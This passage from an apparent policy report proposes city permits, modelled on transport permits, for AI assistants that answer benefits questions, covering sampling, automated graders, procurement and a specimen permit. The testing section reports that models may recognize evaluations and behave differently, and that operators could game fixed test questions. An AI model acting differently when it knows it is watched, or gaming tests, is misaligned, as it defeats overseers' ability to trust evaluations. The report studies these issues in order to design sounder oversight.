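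The city also needs permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it, so the operator should get written consent from its developer before the contract begins.

### Leaked tests and systems that recognize them

If test questions get into a model's training data, the model can recall the answers without understanding the subject. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the open model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could reproduce 96 percent of the problems in a well-known programming test along with their solutions, compared with 9 percent for one of DeepSeek's models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) covers 47 public models and concludes that leaks mostly raise all the scores together. Leaks are therefore less of a problem for a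 city choosing the best of several models than for a city that requires a minimum score, because a leak can raise a bad system's score above the minimum.

An operator could cheat more simply by preparing good answers to the questions it expects. The city should therefore keep its questions private, as Majithia and colleagues did with part of their collection of 22,066. But after the first test, the questions will be in the operator's logs, so the city needs new ones for each test. It would also need new ones as the benefit rules change.

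Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, though not perfectly, using the internal activity of each of the six models they studied. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, or worse because it concludes that its actions have no consequences. The practical importance of this is uncertain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models which remark that they are being tested behave much the same anyway, but it also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

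Sampling live answers avoids most of these problems because the assistant answers before anyone selects the answer for review. But graders know only what the resident typed, so an answer may look right and still be wrong for someone who never mentioned a second job. With a test question, the city knows all the facts. It is therefore best to use live answers to measure the error rate, and hidden test questions before launch and for rare subjects.

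### Automated graders

Reading 3,000 answers by hand is slow, so operators will want to use a second AI model as the grader. Vals AI compared its automated grader with human experts on 124 criteria and found that they agreed on 80.6 percent. The researchers behind *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), show how to correct for such mistakes. Put in terms of errors, their formula is:

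true error rate = (share of answers flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose the grader catches 90 percent of serious errors but also flags 5 percent of good answers. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent, 100,000 answers contain 500 errors. The grader flags 450 of them and 4,975 good answers, so the raw error rate is 5.4 percent, more than ten times the true rate. The formula corrects this to 0.5 percent.

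The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the false alarm rate. If the city estimated that rate at 4.5 percent when it was really 5, the formula would give about 1.1 percent, and a good service would appear to fail. To estimate the rate to within half a percentage point, specialists would have to grade about 7,300 good answers, more than twice the 3,000 they were trying to avoid reading. Skipping the correction is worse. In one comparison of real models in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), uncorrected 90 percent confidence intervals never contained the true value when the grader was substantially biased.

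Automated graders are therefore poor at proving that errors are rare, but they can search all 100,000 answers for suspicious ones, which no human team could do. The grader should preferably come from a different developer than the assistant, since two versions of one model may share the same mistakes. Human graders also make mistakes, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that these carry over into any automated grader that the city calibrates against their grades. The city can estimate how often its specialists are wrong by having them unknowingly grade some answers twice.

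### Results, processes and bans

The accuracy rule above requires a result and leaves the method to the operator. The city can also require a process or ban an act.

| Kind of rule | Example for the benefits assistant | How the city checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Result | No more than 20 serious errors in 3,000 answers | Specialists read a random sample |
| Process | Keep a log of every conversation, and connect residents who ask for a person to city staff | Auditors compare the logs with test conversations and place test requests |
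| Ban | Never ask for the PIN of a benefits card | Software searches every conversation |

A result rule works better when the failure is common enough to count and the company knows more than the city about how to prevent it. The city doesn't have to decide which model or search method works best, and the company may switch to a better one as soon as it appears. The company also knows its target in advance, unlike California's robotaxi operators.

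Process rules suit failures that the city cannot measure well, and they supply the logs the city needs to sample answers under result rules. They are also easy to check, because the city can see whether each answer has a model version recorded beside it. But an operator may perform a required step without improving anything. Human review is the best example, since it sounds like a strong safeguard. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, a wrong suggestion from the chatbot cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds on easy questions. On hard questions, caseworkers were only 65 percent accurate even when every suggestion was correct, because they did not always follow the suggestions. A city that requires human review should therefore also sample the reviewed answers.

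A rule requiring handover to a person is worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because some residents need a decision about their own case. GOV.UK Chat couldn't yet hand users over to a person when the Government Digital Service described its pilots. The rule should include a maximum waiting time, because otherwise an operator could comply by providing a telephone number that nobody answers.

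Bans are best for acts that are never right, that software or a reader can recognize with little argument, and that do serious harm even once. Asking for a PIN meets all three tests. Giving misleading advice fails the second, because people would argue over each case. If it were banned, an operator that feared the penalty might make the assistant refuse to answer useful questions.

No sample can prove that an operator has kept to a ban. During its pilots, GOV.UK Chat withstood all 508 attempts to trick it into harmful or inappropriate replies. By the same arithmetic as before, that record is compatible with one successful attack in about 170 attempts, and future attackers may be more skilled. The city should therefore treat a single confirmed violation as a breach, but match the penalty to the operator's response. An operator that blocks the fault within a day and warns the affected residents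 might pay a small fixed sum, while one that lets it recur should face suspension.

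## Which transport permit mechanisms would work for public AI services?

A city could require a permit for every AI system that deals with residents in its name, regardless of which department runs it or what it costs. Purchasing rules alone miss many of these systems. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities. In those cities, departments mostly acquired AI outside formal bidding, through purchasing cards, free subscriptions, donations or another government's contract, often on the supplier's own terms.

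Three of the cities had added a separate AI review, which can also cover free tools. It mattered whether reviewers could refuse a purchase. In one city that required the review before any purchase, an official turned down a supplier that called its model's performance "proprietary". In other cities reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards.

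Such a permit would govern only what the city does in its own name, so it would probably avoid most of the preemption and free speech problems that a permit for private AI advisers would face. The city would enforce it through the contract, by withholding payment or ending the service. Cities have little experience using such permits for AI, so any judgment about which transport mechanisms would carry over is an inference.

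### How an assistant differs from a scooter

Sidewalks have room for only so many scooters, so a company values its place there and the city can give that place to a rival. Twenty AI assistants, however, could answer benefits questions in the same city without getting in each other's way, so the city would not need to cap their number to prevent crowding. A resident who dislikes the city's assistant can also use an ordinary chatbot, which the city's permit does not cover. But the city does control its name, website and case records, which an operator needs to offer more than an ordinary chatbot can.

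A city that relies on complaints will hear much less about a bad assistant than about a bad scooter company. Anyone who passes a scooter lying across a ramp can report it, but usually the only person who sees a wrong answer is the one who asked, and they asked because they didn't know the right one. A parent wrongly told that she earns too much for food assistance may simply not apply, which leaves no refusal letter or appeal to count. But an assistant can keep a complete record of what it told people, while a parking photograph shows a scooter at only one moment, so a city could find wrong answers by having someone read the record.

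When a city removes its scooters, riders can walk, drive or take the bus. Removing an AI assistant may be much harder. Suppose the assistant has replaced 20,000 ten-minute phone calls a month, which is about 3,300 hours, or the work of some 24 people. If the city has let those people go, it can't switch the assistant off, and the operator knows this. The American military has had the same problem. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Anthropic's Claude. According to the report, if the company had told them to stop using it, the government would have used its powers to keep it until it had a replacement.

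Waymo both operates its taxis and writes the software that drives them, so a regulator that restricts the company can expect it to repair the fault. The operator of a city's AI assistant, however, often rents the model from a developer that has no contract with the city. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls this a "David and Goliath problem" in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026). The first draft of the federal AI clause would have made a small company that sold a document tool built on Claude responsible for Anthropic's compliance, which the company might have been unable to verify.

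*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the final federal clause requires a contractor to make reasonable efforts to give the agency at least 30 days with a major new model version before it replaces the old one. If the developer controls the date, the contractor only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the new version.

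That can leave little time. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. If an operator took the full five business days to pass this on, a city would have 54 days left. Two specialists each reading 3,000 of the replacement's answers, at ten minutes an answer, would need more than twelve weeks. Four specialists sharing the work would need about six weeks, so the city could finish in time only if it had arranged for extra readers beforehand.

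### Starting small

The table gives a verdict on each of the main transport mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Would it work for an assistant? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Staged permission | Yes, probably better than for robotaxis | Graders read answers before each new stage |
| Growth earned by results | In part | Correct answers earn new tasks, and popularity earns nothing |
| Limited operating domain | Yes | A list of approved tasks replaces the map |
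| Standardized data feed | In part | Counts go to the city and conversations to an analyst |
| Incident reports with deadlines | Only with a duty to look for faults | A sudden change in the answers starts the clock |
| Access standards | Yes | Graders test each language separately |
| Funded independent analyst | Yes, and the need is greater | Cities share the cost |
| Graduated sanctions | Yes, if the city keeps a staffed alternative | The city narrows the tasks instead of cutting a fleet |
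| Short renewals | Yes | The city keeps what a successor would need |

SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025), a San Francisco proposal for robotaxis that is not in force, is the most detailed plan for staged permission. It has five stages, from testing with a safety driver to citywide commercial service. A driverless pilot could have 50 cars per 250,000 residents, running in the evenings at up to 25 miles an hour, mainly in quiet districts. The last stage allows 1,000 cars per 250,000 residents at any hour. The standards tighten as the fleet grows, from one unplanned stop of more than two minutes per 200 miles in a pilot to one per 8,000 miles in a citywide service. A company that misses a standard may be put on provisional status or moved back a stage.

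SFCTA tested the plan on an invented company called Omicron, because real companies did not report enough data. Omicron had one crash, which damaged only property, in its first 309,000 driverless miles. This put its crash rate above the human average, so it went on provisional status. But a company exactly as safe as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one such crash in that distance.

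Serious errors in answers should be easier to count than crashes. An assistant that answers 5,000 questions in its first month gives graders more than enough answers for a test of 3,000. If 5 percent of its answers turned out to be seriously wrong, 250 people would have received a seriously wrong answer, compared with 5,000 people a month at full volume. Before the first month, the city could run the assistant without showing its answers to residents. Staff would answer the questions as usual, and graders would compare their answers with the assistant's.

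Earned growth gave Seattle's scooter companies an incentive because each extra scooter could bring in fares. An AI operator that receives a flat fee has little reason to want more users, since each question adds to its computing bill, so the city would have to pay more as the service grew. The equivalent of Seattle's trips per scooter would be questions per resident, a measure that could reward confident wrong answers because people may well like them. The city should instead let an operator with good test results add tasks, such as explaining appeals. Once the assistant has shown that it handles a task well, the city has no reason to limit how much residents use it for that task.

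A limited operating domain may be the most useful mechanism to copy, because it let California take Waymo off the freeways without ending its service in the cities. A list of approved tasks could work the same way, but it would be harder to tell whether a question is on the list than whether a car is on a freeway. For example, someone who writes "I lost my job and my landlord wants me out" is asking about unemployment benefits and housing law at once. If 10 percent of 100,000 monthly questions fell outside the list and the assistant recognized 95 percent of those, it would still answer 500 questions a month that it should have passed to staff. Graders therefore need to test for questions the assistant wrongly refuses as well as those it wrongly answers.

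An explicit list also deals with a contradiction that Tillipman found in the first federal draft, which required truthful answers but banned refusals based on the supplier's own policies. Some suppliers make a model refuse legal or medical questions because it answers them unreliably. If the city decides which tasks the assistant must handle and tests it on them, the supplier has less reason to make that decision itself.

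### Finding out what went wrong

Cities can share a data format for scooters because every trip has a start, an end and a route. A conversation with an AI assistant has no such standard form and is far more private. The city's feed could therefore carry only what is easy to count, such as the topic, the language, the model version and whether the assistant handed the person to staff. An independent analyst would receive the transcripts.

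The final federal clause has a similar requirement for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out several steps by themselves. According to Zava, the contractor must provide a summary of the steps and sources that the system recorded. Cities would also need someone to maintain a common format, as the Open Mobility Foundation does for scooter data. The GovAI Coalition is an obvious candidate. Kim and Kesari report that San José's council approved the coalition's conversion into an independent nonprofit in April 2026.

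Incident reports work fairly well for robotaxis because the company learns of a crash or a stranded car at once, but a wrong answer from an AI service may go unnoticed. The federal clause requires contractors to give notice within seven days of identifying a change that makes the model less truthful or weakens its safeguards, and to report a material violation within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. An operator that never checks its system's answers will never identify a harmful change, so the seven-day period may never begin. Permits that require reporting therefore also need to require checks. If the operator asks the system a fixed set of test questions every day, a sudden shift in the answers can start the seven-day period, even before anyone knows whether the new answers are worse.

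Public AI services need an independent analyst more than transport does. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, an official said they had asked suppliers for statistics on their models but did not know which values were good. Staff in another city bought a chatbot without discussing with the supplier that it might give false information. Participants wanted someone else to vet AI systems for them.

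Reading 3,000 answers a quarter would be expensive. It takes about 4,000 hours a year, or $240,000 at an assumed $60 an hour. Over the seven years of an average contract, the reading alone would cost almost $1.7 million, more than the median contract in the national collection that Kim and Kesari analyzed, which was worth about $1 million.

Ten cities in one state could share a single sample if they used the same assistant, because most of the benefit rules would be the same. Each would pay $24,000 a year. A joint sample could hide a badly configured assistant in one city, so each city should add about 300 answers of its own per quarter, bringing its total to roughly $48,000 a year. In Seattle, permit fees cover the cost of oversight. An operator selling to a city would add the fee to its price, so the city would pay either way. A separate fund would still help, because it would make the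 checks harder to cut from a later budget.

New York's waiting-time standard worked because it measured something wheelchair users noticed. For an AI assistant, the equivalent measures are whether people get correct answers in their own language and how long they wait for a human. These conditions should cost operators much less than accessible cars did. Testing is the main expense of adding Vietnamese, and reading 299 answers twice takes about 100 hours. Low use is a poor reason to skip the test, just as it is a poor reason to leave out a ramp.

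### Keeping a hold on the operator

A city that pays the operator can apply mild sanctions more easily than one that licenses scooters, because it can deduct a penalty from its next payment instead of collecting a fine. It can also narrow the list of tasks, which is equivalent to cutting a scooter fleet. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft of the federal clause required written notice and a chance to correct the problem before an agency ended a contract for cause. Those steps are fair before ending a contract, but a city should be able to narrow the tasks immediately while the two sides argue.

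The city also needs the technical means to do it. Sanchez-Graells describes model clauses from the Society for Computers & Law, an association for technology lawyers, that include an off switch and a duty to return to an earlier version when the system malfunctions. Since the assistant runs on the city's website, the city can control the switch itself. Whether the city would use the switch depends on who would answer residents' questions instead. In the earlier example, a city that kept eight of its 24 telephone staff could still take a third of the calls. If these staff handled the questions outside the assistant's tasks every day, they would also keep up with the rules.

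Short renewals suit AI better than scooters, because models change within months and the operator has no warehouse costs to recover. Kim and Kesari want shorter contracts with the rule "no test, no renewal". They note that governments often react to a failed AI project by signing a longer contract with a bigger supplier, as Michigan did. But a short term does little good if no other supplier can take over. Staff learn the supplier's system instead of the process behind it, and Arkansas could not explain the details of a model that helped determine people's Medicaid benefits. The city should therefore own the logs, the test questions and the assistant's written instructions, so that a new supplier could start from them.

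### What one city can ask for

A single city is a small customer. Suppliers told officials interviewed by Johnson and colleagues that basic information was their intellectual property, and some would not say whether they would train models on the city's data. One city that struggled to reach its supplier discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls. The Defense Department, by contrast, is the federal government's biggest buyer of technology, so its conditions can become de facto rules for the industry, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026).

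Joint purchasing gives cities more bargaining power, and they often buy from the same sellers. Ten suppliers accounted for more than $715 million of the potential value of the 621 state contracts that Kim and Kesari cite. But a city that joins another government's contract often can't change the terms. Cities would do better to agree on shared conditions for logs, notice of changes and the right to test, with each city adding its own conditions for tasks, languages and staffing.

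The final federal clause could supply part of that core. For example, it lets an agency run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it. Suppliers that accept this from federal agencies would find it hard to argue that it is unworkable for a city. Zava recommends that private buyers copy the clause's structure without assuming that they have the government's bargaining power, which is sensible advice for cities too.

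### Objections to governing AI by contract

Others have proposed licenses or purchasing rules for AI on a much larger scale. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate to create an agency to license the most capable models. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that federal purchasing can impose a licensing mandate even though a June 2026 executive order disclaims one.

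Tillipman is wary of relying on contracts in this way because they bind only the parties that sign them, nobody debates them in public, and the remedies usually come after the damage. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* adds that limits in a contract may weaken the political pressure for a proper law. Both arguments are convincing for surveillance and weapons. A benefits assistant is an easier case, since legislatures have already made the benefit rules and the permit only requires the assistant to state them correctly. But someone who relies on a private AI adviser would need a law, because the permit would not cover that adviser.

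Long lists of conditions may hurt small suppliers most. Tillipman expected the non-negotiable parts of the first federal draft to burden small and medium-sized companies more than large ones, which could absorb the cost. The Professional Services Council, which represents federal contractors, told GSA that passing the revised draft's duties on to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, was unworkable (PSC 2026). The final clause is less demanding because a contractor can show compliance through subcontractors' statements and a record of its own checks, and some duties no longer extend to open models.

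Small companies are still rare in direct federal deals. GSA signed its first direct contract with a small business under OneGov, its program of government-wide technology agreements, only in October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). Cities could help by paying for the graders, because reading 3,000 answers costs the same for a company with one customer as for one with fifty. They could also scale any bond to the value of the contract. Standard terms help too, since a small company can prepare for them once. Some conditions will still keep out some small suppliers, but the failure of the Los Angeles schools chatbot shows why a city might accept that.

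Unequal rules between cities are less of a problem for an assistant than for a robotaxi, because a robotaxi can cross three cities in one ride, while a benefits conversation stays with one city's service. They would instead hurt residents of cities with weaker permits or none. Those would probably be smaller cities, whose employees were less likely to know about the available guidance and peer networks in the study by Johnson and colleagues. State governments could reduce the gap by writing the common core and paying for the shared sample.

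Officials can also use conditions to impose political views. GSA removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles" from its final clause after objections, but the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that she supports testing for bias but worries that this phrase could mean different things to different people. Tillipman objected that the first draft let the government run such tests without disclosing its methods. A mayor could abuse a permit in the same way, for instance by marking answers as errors when they explain which immigrants qualify for a benefit. The best protection is to define every error by reference to a published benefit rule and have outside specialists grade the answers and publish their results, so that an official who dislikes a benefit would have to change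 the rule itself.

The most serious objection is that many cities have too few staff to check anything. Many employees in the seven-city study thought suppliers should monitor their own systems, but they also reported that suppliers often provided no evaluations after launch. Tillipman accepts that weak capacity is the best argument for a strict standard clause, but wants governments to build the capacity instead. Sharing an analyst between cities would help. A small city can't save money by reading fewer answers than a large one, because the sample size it needs hardly depends on how many questions residents ask. If it can't pay for the reading alone or with others, it should not let an assistant give advice on benefits. It could still offer a search tool that shows people the official pages.

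### A specimen permit

A permit for the example assistant, which answers 100,000 benefits questions a month, might have ten clauses. The numbers are illustrative.

1. Tasks. The assistant may explain who qualifies for the benefits on the attached list and how to apply for or renew them. After separate approval, it may also explain appeals and overpayments. It passes every other question to city staff.
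2. Stages. The service starts with 5,000 questions a month, then may answer 30,000, then any number. It must pass the test in clause 3 before each increase.
3. Accuracy. Each quarter an assessor reads 3,000 answers drawn at random. Up to 20 serious errors is a pass. With 21 to 39, the operator submits a corrective plan. With 40 or more, it also pays liquidated damages.
4. Records. The operator logs every conversation with the model version, sends it to the assessor within a day and deletes it after 18 months unless a dispute is open.
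5. Changes. The operator may not replace the model until the new one has passed the test in clause 3 on recent questions. It passes on any notice from the developer within two working days.
6. Sudden shifts. The operator puts the same 500 questions to the assistant every day. If more than 25 answers change in substance, it tells the city within 24 hours and the assessor reads 1,000 new answers. More than seven serious errors is a failure, and the operator must correct the fault and notify the residents it can trace.
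7. Access. The assessor reads 299 further answers per quarter in each of the city's main languages besides English. Seven or more serious errors in any language require a corrective plan. In office hours, anyone who asks for a person reaches one within ten minutes.
8. Assessor. The city chooses the assessor, pays it from a separate fund and publishes the results without personal details.
9. Restrictions. After a failed test or a sudden shift, or to prevent serious harm, the city may immediately narrow the tasks, return the service to an earlier stage or switch it off. The operator may request a hearing within 21 days before someone outside the office that imposed the restriction.
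10. Term. The permit lasts two years. The city renews it for one year at a time, and only if the service has passed its last four quarterly tests. At the end the city keeps the logs, test questions and instructions, and the operator continues for up to 90 days while a successor prepares.

Suppose the service has reached the last stage, where it is approved for appeals and overpayments, and 0.5 percent of its answers contain a serious error. The developer then updates the model without announcing it, and the rate doubles to 1 percent. The number of people who get a seriously wrong answer rises from about 17 a day to 33.

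On Tuesday the operator tells the city that 70 answers to the daily questions have changed. The operator can't go back to the earlier version because the developer no longer offers it. The city uses clause 9 to send questions about appeals and overpayments to staff. If these are 8 percent of all questions, staff receive about 270 a day, which would keep about six people busy at ten minutes each. The city leaves the rest of the service running because even the worse version may make fewer serious errors than tired helpline staff.

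On Wednesday the assessor starts reading 1,000 answers given since the update. Eight readers take just over a week and find ten serious errors, so the service fails. The check would miss a doubling like this about 22 percent of the time and would wrongly fail an unchanged service about 13 percent of the time. Because the check can be wrong, a failure leads to restrictions and repairs but not to a fine.

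The operator finds that the new model often gives a firm answer before it mentions a condition. It rewrites the assistant's instructions, and a second sample of 1,000 answers has four serious errors. The city restores the two tasks about three weeks after the update. Before the repair, the assistant gives up to 230 more wrong answers than it otherwise would have, and the operator looks for the people who received them. The operator pays no damages because the error rate never rose above 1 percent and it met its deadlines.

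Without clause 6, the city would have relied on the quarterly test. If the update had come halfway through the quarter, the average error rate would have been 0.75 percent, and the service would have had about a one-in-three chance of passing. About 750 more residents would have received a wrong answer before the quarter ended.

The result would be different if the operator had switched to a cheaper model without testing it. That would breach clause 5 whatever the error rate, and the city could return the service to 5,000 questions a month. In the first case, the developer caused the problem but is not bound by the permit. The operator could recover the cost of the repair only if its contract with the developer allowed it.
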